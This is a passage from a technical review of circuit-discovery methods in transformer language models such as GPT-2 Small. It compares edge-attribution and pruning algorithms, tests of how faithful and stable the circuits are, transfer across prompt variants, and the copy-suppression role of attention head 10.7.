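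Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, looking for circuits that use 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG included. Many of the heads EAP chose had no incoming edges, so they carried no information about the prompt, and removing them left its circuits with 100 and 200 edges empty. On the name task, neither method got past a faithfulness of about 0.6 in logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

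EAP-IG is better than EAP at picking out the few dozen edges that matter most, and this seems to account for much of its advantage. Its estimates of each edge's effect aren't consistently more accurate than EAP's.

### Learning which edges to keep

Scoring edges separately ignores how they work together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead adjust all edges at once. They leave the model's weights alone and give each edge from j to i a mask value m_ji between 0 and 1. The input to component i then becomes

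Σ_j [ m_ji · y_j + (1 − m_ji) · ỹ_j ]

where y_j is component j's output in the masked run and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent looks for masks that keep the KL divergence low while a penalty pushes the number of open edges down. At the end, each mask value is rounded to 0 or 1. The method needs more memory than a normal run because every component now reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model can no longer keep one shared running sum.

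Bhaskar and colleagues tested the circuits on prompts they had not used in the search, which earlier studies had not done. They used a version of the name task with 30 templates and compared circuits with about 3.4% of the edges, or roughly 1,100:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts in search | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts in search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
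| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

They calculate that choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only edge pruning did better than chance. Edge pruning also matched ACDC's faithfulness with fewer edges, using 1.2% of them (about 390) where ACDC used 3.2% (about 1,040). On simpler tasks, such as the name task with one template, the methods' results were closer.

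These methods all need a corrupted prompt for each clean one, which someone has to design. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding random noise. Each head or edge has a learned weight λ, and its activation h becomes λh + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is noise with the same mean and variance as the activations in the batch. Training keeps the output close to the original model's while adding as much noise as possible, and the least noisy parts form the circuit. Bian and colleagues report smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods on both the name and year tasks. However, the mean of the noise comes from the task's own prompts, so the noise is not neutral. Wang and colleagues had avoided this kind of average in the name task.

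### One search program for many behaviours

All these searches start from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka trained a single program, or policy, to prune graphs in general. The policy begins with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step, it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge that leads out of one component, or stop. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target.

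The policy learned from twelve behaviours, but these covered only three tasks (name, year and docstring), with four variants of each. Khadka then tested it on seven other behaviours without further training. On one of these, a simple syllogism, it found a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83. After brief extra training on that task, it found a circuit of 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.92.

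He also ran ACDC and EAP-IG on the same graph to find each algorithm's smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. He measured faithfulness with his KL-based score on twenty pairs of prompts for each behaviour. The policy's figures for the last seven rows include the extra training.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (faithfulness) | EAP-IG: edges (faithfulness) | Learned policy: edges (faithfulness) |
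|---|---|---|---|
| Right name (IOI) | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Later year | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Docstring argument | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
| Acronym | 103 (0.94) | 100 (0.91) | 445 (0.96) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
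| Opposite syllogism | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Country's capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) |

On most behaviours, ACDC, the oldest of the three, found the smallest circuit that met the target, with between 0.2% and 1.5% of all edges. It never reached the target on capitals. The policy needs only about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, but training it took around 600,000, and the extra training takes about 40,000 more for each new behaviour. Khadka argues that a program can learn to prune and then apply the skill to behaviours it has not seen, but he does not claim that this saves computation overall.

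On the new behaviours, the policy recovered 42 of the 44 components named in published circuits. However, a circuit with several hundred edges can connect many of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers, so it could include some of the named components by chance.

Khadka left out induction, although its mechanism is among the best understood. His starting set would have needed around 16,000 edges, half the graph, to contain a faithful circuit. The ranking may partly explain this, but the result also fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 Small can still copy to some extent without its five strongest induction heads.

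### Living and non-living things

A broader behaviour also needed a large share of the graph. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", where it should be a thing. Because many nouns can complete each sentence, they measured the average logit of 450 nouns for people minus that of 450 nouns for things. They applied EAP-IG and chose the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

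GPT-2 Small and two other models needed between 7% and 13% of their edges. The fourth model, Qwen 3 4B, needed 1.7%, though it is about thirty times larger than GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer was by far the most important component, and attention heads mattered much less than MLP layers. A random circuit of the same size scored 88 percentage points lower than the one found by the search, so the choice of edges matters even in a circuit this large.

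The 85% figure applies only to sentences that the model handles well. GPT-2 Small had the right preference on both sentences in 4,721 of 9,532 pairs, or 49.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the search, Punzo and colleagues discarded the other pairs and those where the model's preference was weak. The circuit therefore doesn't explain why the model fails on about half of the pairs.

### Size against score

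Targets such as 85% and 0.9 are conventions, and the size of a circuit depends on them. Conmy and colleagues' results for the docstring task show how much the size depends on the target. They used the four-layer model without MLP layers, whose graph has 1,377 edges.

| Circuit | Edges | KL from full model | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
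| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-traced heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-traced heads, described connections only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

Reducing the edges from 1,377 to 258 raises KL divergence by 0.33. Reducing them from 258 to 34 raises it by another 0.87, about thirteen times as much per edge removed. The 34-edge circuit is easy to draw and study, but on average it scores a wrong argument name higher than the right one. The 258-edge circuit does the task slightly better than the model but is too complex to read at a glance.

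### Agreement with hand-traced circuits

The last row of the table also shows the risk of judging search algorithms against hand-traced circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed the connections in the docstring circuit but lacked the software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues tested them, the circuit failed at the task. Yet ACDC recovered this circuit best. It scored 0.98 for docstrings, against 0.87 for names and 0.85 for years, where 1 means perfect separation of circuit edges from other edges and 0.5 means chance.

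The reference circuits for GPT-2 Small, against which search algorithms are graded, are also partly guesswork. Wang and colleagues described how groups of heads feed into each other, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges. For the year circuit, they left out many of the early connections into the heads' queries because these would have made up more than half of the total. If an algorithm omits some of the edges in a reference circuit, either the algorithm or the reference may be wrong. Behaviours that no one has traced have no reference circuit.

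Two circuits can also share most of their components and still work differently. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming a capital's country with its circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. Of all the components in either circuit, 58% are in both. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. Losing one edge can break a circuit, as EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement shows, but it barely changes an overlap score.

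Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring faithfulness directly. A direct measurement is better evidence that a circuit can do the task, though they suspect that one of their category circuits scored well partly because it left out heads that work against the right answer. Other researchers have since found that many circuits fail stricter tests or change with the choice of prompts.

### Locating and explaining

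Researchers have used search algorithms to find circuits in GPT-2 Small for tasks including syllogisms, capitals, categories, multiple-choice questions and animacy. Most of these results are lists of edges. An edge from one head to another's query shows that the connection matters on the prompts used, but not what information passes along it or what the receiving head does with that information.

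Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small predicts pronouns. They ran it on sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". The search found a route from the name to the word "is" and from there to the end of the sentence. To find out what the heads on this route do, they looked at them in the intact model. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend from "is" back to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend from the end of the sentence to "is". These patterns suggest a rough role for each of the four heads. The most connected component in the graph is MLP 7 at "is", and it is still unclear what it computes.

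The circuits have also become too large for this kind of follow-up to be routine. Bhaskar and colleagues applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small, and found a circuit of 1,041 edges that nearly matched the full model's accuracy on logic puzzles. They examined only a small region of it by hand. They add that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes the answer. In GPT-2 Small, Khadka's 650-edge circuit for capitals shows which connections help the model get from "France" to "Paris", but not where the model stores the fact or how it retrieves it.

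## Whether circuit scores survive changes of metric, sample and prompt

A circuit's score depends on how researchers test it as well as on which parts it contains. The 26 heads of the name circuit, for example, have scored from 64% to 96%, so a single percentage isn't enough to establish how much of the behaviour they explain. Since 2024, several groups have varied the metric, the sample and the wording of the prompts to check which claims are still supported.

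### Heads, connections and averages

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied the name circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) and found that faithfulness is highly sensitive to how the circuit is tested. One choice is whether to ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, in which each group of heads feeds particular later groups, but they tested it by ablating heads. As with the docstring circuit, ablating heads is the more lenient test, because a head left intact keeps even the connections that the description leaves out. For example, if the duplicate-token heads also sent information directly to the name movers, only ablating connections would block it.

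Researchers also have to decide how to average. They can divide the circuit's average score by the model's, or calculate a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. In an invented example, the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5. Both average 2.05, so the first method gives a faithfulness of 100%. The second method averages ratios of 90% and 500%, which gives 295%.

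Real prompts can produce even more extreme ratios. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured unfaithfulness on single prompts:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

For subject–verb agreement, Q is how far the probabilities shift towards the right verb form when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one. On one prompt in GPT-2 Small, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but larger circuits for the same prompt reached about 80. Values this high usually occur when Q_model is close to zero, because dividing even a small gap by a tiny number gives a large ratio.

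Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely harmless. On prompts where the model's own effect was small, the relative error tended to be large but the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be small. They attribute this to the most important edges contributing much less on these prompts while the many minor edges contribute almost as much as usual, so that a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total. Researchers can therefore reasonably discount a very poor ratio on a single prompt, but for the same reason they shouldn't rely on an average of such ratios.

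### Three hypothesis tests

A percentage also needs something to compare it with. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do the task as well as the model does. On a random prompt, each should have about the same chance of outscoring the other. Shi and colleagues allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points from an even split.
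- Independence: the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task. Once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining parts' scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
- Minimality: the circuit should have no idle edges. To see what an idle edge looks like, researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. An edge of the circuit fails if removing it doesn't clearly matter more than that.

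They first tried the tests on two transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so that the true circuits were known. These met the criteria. The circuits that researchers had found in trained models did less well:

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring argument | Four-layer attention-only model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
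| Right name (IOI) | GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both GPT-2 Small circuits fail every test, but some failures are more serious than others. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit would therefore fail if it scored slightly below the model on every prompt, but pass if it scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half.

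Failing the independence test is more serious, because it means something outside the circuit still tracks the model's performance. The name circuit's failure agrees with the greedy completeness search, which had already found components whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently.

When Shi and colleagues tested minimality, they could remove about half the edges in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit without losing faithfulness. Some of the excess edges probably come from Conmy and colleagues' reconstructions of the circuits, which Shi and colleagues used. The reconstruction for the name task includes many edges that Wang and colleagues never claimed were necessary.

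Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests comparing each circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 Small circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, although the name circuit contains only about 3%. The 10% missing from a random circuit can include essential edges, and losing a few of those is enough to make the circuit fail. Knocking out either GPT-2 Small circuit also did more damage than knocking out an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model.

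With resample ablation, knocking out either circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit. They describe the three main tests as stringent and the published circuits as far from random, which is a fair defence of the circuits as partial accounts. However, a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the data don't show a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss real problems. The induction circuit's pass on independence is therefore weaker evidence than the other circuits' failures.

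### The worst prompts

A good average can hide prompts on which circuit and model disagree completely. To find them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every possible way. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit with resample ablation and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's:

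| Circuit | Average KL | 99th percentile | Worst pair found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name (IOI) | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring argument | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even on average, the name circuit matches the model poorly. Its average divergence of 5.15 nats means that it typically gives the model's likely tokens about 1/170 of the probability the model gives them. For the year circuit, the fraction is about 1/8.

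The year circuit's worst cases are also mild, since its most likely ending matched the model's in all ten of the worst pairs. These pairs combine a late start year, such as one ending in 94, with a corrupted prompt whose year ends in 01. Only five two-digit endings are valid after 94, while almost all are valid after 01, so any influence from the corrupted prompt moves probability to wrong answers. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say that this was predictable.

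The name circuit fails less predictably. Its worst pairs often involve a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. This fits Zhang and colleagues' later finding that information about the object reaches the name movers through heads that the original account omits. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's dataset has only eight objects, so other objects might cause failures as well.

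These scores depend heavily on how the prompts were paired. In the original dataset, a clean prompt and its corrupted partner differ only in the names they contain. In the pairs used for these scores, they could also differ in place and object, so everything outside the circuit carried information about an unrelated sentence. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt with an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. Part of the divergence therefore measures interference from the other sentence. KL divergence also covers every token in the vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues had only tried to explain the choice between two names.

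uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairing, and there is a case for it. If a circuit contained everything that matters for the task, misleading input to the rest of the model shouldn't change the answer. The results are good evidence that important parts lie outside the name and docstring circuits, but they don't tell us how often those parts affect the result when the surrounding sentence is held fixed.

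Random sampling can also miss the worst pairs, so the figures in the last column are only the worst found. Sampling can still bound a high percentile, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sixth-largest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. They treat the million pairs as only about 1,000 independent samples because the pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts.

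### New samples from the same dataset

Search algorithms can return a different circuit when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind. The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of the model's edges. Circuits found from separate halves of the same dataset had an overlap index of 0.58, meaning they shared about 73% of their edges. This is far more than the roughly 5% that two random sets of that size would share, but about a quarter of the edges still depend on which prompts are used.

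Wu and colleagues attribute some of this instability to EAP-IG, the search method that scores edges by averaging gradients between a corrupted and a clean prompt. It gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the activation on an edge changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step:

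EAP-IG: score = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) · Σ_k g_k

CEAP: score = Σ_k g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is one coordinate of the activation after k of K steps, and g_k is the gradient of the task metric at that point. The edge's score is the sum of the scores of all coordinates. Suppose there are two steps, and the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first and stays at 1 in the second. If the gradients are 2 and 10, EAP-IG gives a score of 6, although the activation didn't change while the gradient was 10. CEAP gives 2.

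Wu and colleagues compared the methods on the name, year and subject–verb agreement tasks, in GPT-2 Small and three other models. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from datasets of about 10,000. The circuits that CEAP found in different samples overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, while faithfulness was about the same. Some of the variation between samples therefore comes from the search method rather than the model.

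The choice of method can matter more than the choice of sample. On ordinary name prompts in GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues' circuits with 5% of the edges had a faithfulness of 0.07 with the original EAP, 0.73 with EAP-IG and 0.94 when they patched every edge directly. Because direct patching is slow, they used only 200 prompts for it, compared with 600 for the other methods. A low EAP score here is weak evidence that no compact circuit exists.

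### Altered name prompts

Wang and colleagues had tried repeating both names, which should defeat the three-step procedure, but only on the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well, by adding "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. In a harder version, they added another sentence about Mary, so that her name occurred three times and John's only twice. They ran the model and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

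| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model does worse on the altered prompts, but the circuit does almost as well as before and far outscores the model. The circuit therefore becomes a less accurate account of the model with each sentence added to the prompt, even though it would pass a test of whether it still gives the right answer.

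Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high score to the test's use of mean ablation. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". Mean ablation removes what these heads write at every other position, so the circuit gets no signal that "Mary" has also occurred before. The S-inhibition heads can then suppress only "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends mainly to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject. The ablation causes the effect, and the full model does not rely on it.

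They then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both new circuits used all the heads of the original one, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%, and the added connections came from the extra name tokens. This is the best evidence for the original circuit. The same heads seem to handle a wider range of sentences than the ones in which Wang and colleagues found them, even though the three-step procedure can't fully describe what they do.

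The prompt's wording matters too. Wang and colleagues' "Mary had a good day" repeats the name as often as "Mary was happy" but lowered the model's logit difference further, to 1.23. The two datasets may differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as the model's score on "prompts with both names repeated".

### One task, several circuits

Searches on different versions of a task can lead to quite different circuits. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts. The prompts came from several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits for the name and year tasks depended on the template in a similar way. Wu and colleagues argue that no one may ever find a comprehensive circuit for a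 task, because people can phrase it in countless ways.

Rai and colleagues tested more directly whether a circuit found on one version of the name task works on another. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2 Small's edges, about 1,600, and ran each on seven kinds of prompt. Rows show the prompts used to find the circuit, and columns show the prompts used to test it:

| Found on | Both orders | Recipient first | Giver first | Letters | Three people | Extra clause | Passive |
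|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders | **0.73** | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Recipient first | 0.53 | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Giver first | 0.85 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.62 | **0.83** | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Three people | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | **0.56** | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Extra clause | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 | **0.56** | 0.51 |
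| Passive | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.37 | **0.52** |

"Recipient first" prompts begin with "Mary and John", and "giver first" prompts with "John and Mary". The letter prompts replace the names with labels such as "Person X". Bold numbers are for circuits tested on new prompts of the same kind used to find them.

For a transfer from variant i to variant j, Rai and colleagues measured how much worse the borrowed circuit did than the one found on j itself:

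shortfall = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D. A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, which was between 3 and 10 percentage points for these variants. Of the seven pairs of variants that differ in only one respect, six transferred in one direction only, and the pair with names and letters failed in both. Across all three models and four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 not at all.

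Rai and colleagues conclude that a model can use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task, and that researchers should look for a circuit for each mechanism. Their GPT-2 Small results support this less clearly than the number of failed transfers suggests. On every variant, the circuit found on giver-first prompts never scores more than six percentage points below the dedicated circuit, the one found on that variant's own prompts, and it often scores much higher. On prompts with an extra clause, it scores 0.89 and the dedicated circuit scores 0.56. It also scores 0.77 on letters and 0.85 on ordinary names, the two variants whose own circuits fail to transfer to each other. Some transfers may therefore have failed because EAP-IG found a poor circuit, and one broad circuit may serve most of these prompts.

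The evidence for a difference between names and letters is stronger than this table alone provides, because the failure also occurred with direct patching. The circuit for ordinary names scored 0.62 on letters, against 0.90 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scored 0.65 on names, against 0.94 for the name circuit. Difficulty could also affect the comparison for some other variants, since GPT-2 Small gets more than 98% of prompts right in either name order but only 61% with three people and 68% with an extra clause.

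A further experiment shows that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of name prompts and prompts that repeat a sequence, then searched for a single circuit in GPT-2 Small. It scored 0.63 on both tasks, about as well as circuits found on each task alone. But the circuit found on names alone scored only 0.24 on sequences, and the one found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on names. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 39% appeared only in the name circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 27% in both. The mixed circuit's scores alone would not reveal that it combined two quite different circuits.

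To separate such mixtures, Rai and colleagues score the edges for each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and search for a circuit in each group. On a mixture of name and sequence prompts in GPT-2 Small, the method produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. Within a single task, it helped most where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other. For the other pairs of variants, the groups showed no consistently clearer pattern than a random split of the prompts. Researchers still have to check any differences in mechanism that the method suggests.

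### Parts that serve many tasks

A circuit can also pass every test on its own task without being specific to that task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the name circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects (cited in Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). That overlap might mean that the model uses the same procedure for both tasks, or that it needs those heads for almost everything.

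To distinguish these possibilities, Li and Subramani looked at six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores, then kept those that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts as the circuit for that task. They set the circuit's activations to zero and measured the loss of accuracy, both on its own task and on the other five. If D(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A from ablating the circuit for task B, then

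specificity gap = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

A gap near zero means that another task's circuit does as much damage as the task's own. They ran the comparison with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a different rule to pass importance back through the layers:

| Parts | Method | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs across the task (median) | Specificity gap |
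|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers are consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating them reduces performance on other tasks almost as much as on their own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

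The choice of search method affected the component-level circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. Researchers who find that two tasks share most of their components should therefore check whether this holds with another method.

Much of the overlap comes from MLP layers. In two of the models, these made up more than 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Zeroing a whole MLP layer removes thousands of neurons at once, so damage to unrelated tasks isn't surprising. Most circuits traced by hand in GPT-2 Small consist mainly of attention heads, so the gap of 0.7 points may not apply to them. The poor transfer between names and sequences in GPT-2 Small suggests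 that its circuits can have task-specific connections. Transfer is a different test, though, because a component can be necessary for both tasks even if neither task's circuit is enough for the other.

Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour general-purpose parts, which could help a model deal with new situations. Reuse is not a defect in the model, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat a list of parts as an explanation of one task, since parts that every task needs don't show what is different about that one. When the parts are shared, the explanation has to come from how they connect and what information they pass on.

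Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 Small are examples of such general-purpose parts. In the name task, they attend to the word after the first "John". The same rule, attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, also fits their role in the year task. In "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the token after the earlier "17" is "32", so the rule leads them to the start year. Later components then use the result to steer attention away from a name in the name task and to raise the logits of later years in the year task.

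## What attention heads do on ordinary text

A head's role in a circuit describes what it does on one kind of prompt, which may be a special case of what it does more generally. In the name circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which attends to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head mainly acts to stop the model from repeating words, and that this accounts for at least 76.9% of its effect. At the time, they knew of no more complete explanation of any component of a language model.

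### Copy suppression

Consider the saying "All's fair in love and war" at the point where the model has read "and". Copy suppression takes three steps:

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

The same thing happens in a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords. After "easy-to-guess", the model tends to predict "Adobe" again, and the head reduces that prediction in favour of "passwords".

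To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of OpenWebText completions where mean-ablating head 10.7 raised the loss most. These completions accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect, and 80% of a sample from them met all three conditions for counting as such a case. A word from the text had to be among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head, the head had to give that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word had to be among the ten that the head suppressed most. The 80% applies only to places where the head is especially useful.

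### Evidence from the weights

Most of the head's effect on loss goes directly to the logits and not through later components, so McDougall and colleagues set out to explain the direct route. They began with an idealised case in which the head attends to one token and that token's position holds no information about any other. Its effect on the logits is then

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

This is a 50,257 by 50,257 table, with a column for each token the head might attend to. The formula uses the first MLP layer's output because GPT-2 Small seems to identify words mainly from it. Deleting the original embeddings from the residual stream just after this layer lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 nats.

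If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token's own number should be among the lowest in its column. It is among the ten lowest for 84.7% of the vocabulary, and many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "this". On real text, when the head gave more than 10% of its attention to an earlier token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

Quite often, though, the head suppressed another token even more, usually a different form of the same word. In a passage about private "prisons", for example, it mainly suppressed "prison". McDougall and colleagues therefore suspect that the head acts on groups of related words, not just exact copies.

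For the second step of the mechanism, they took a predicted token's unembedding vector as the query and compared it with every possible key:

W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the key with the highest score belonged to the predicted token itself. Because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, this result could also arise if the head matched the current word to earlier copies of itself. When McDougall and colleagues put the current word in the query instead of the predicted one, the match was much weaker, which counts against that explanation.

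Real queries and keys contain more than these formulas assume. In the cases where the head mattered most, reducing each key to its token's identity lowered the head's attention to the important tokens by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of only 0.21. Reducing the query to the predicted token also lowered attention a lot in many cases, so the rest of the query clearly matters, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents.

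### How much of the head this explains

The weights show that head 10.7 can suppress copies but not how much else it does. To find out, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's direct output except copy suppression. At each position, their ablation makes two changes:

1. It keeps what the head brings over from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model already predicts most strongly as the next token. It replaces what the head brings over from the rest with averages.
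2. From what remains, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token itself.

At "and" in the saying, this preserves the head's suppression of "love" and little else. They then compared the result with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated

D_kept is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of a model whose head 10.7 can only suppress copies. D_ablated is the same average when the head's direct output is replaced by its mean. A score of 100% would mean that copy suppression reproduces the head's entire direct effect on the predictions.

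| Test | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict which tokens the head can draw on | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Restrict what the head can write | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of completions where ablating the head changes predictions most | KL divergence | 88.1% |
| Both restrictions | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
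| Recompute attention from predicted tokens alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

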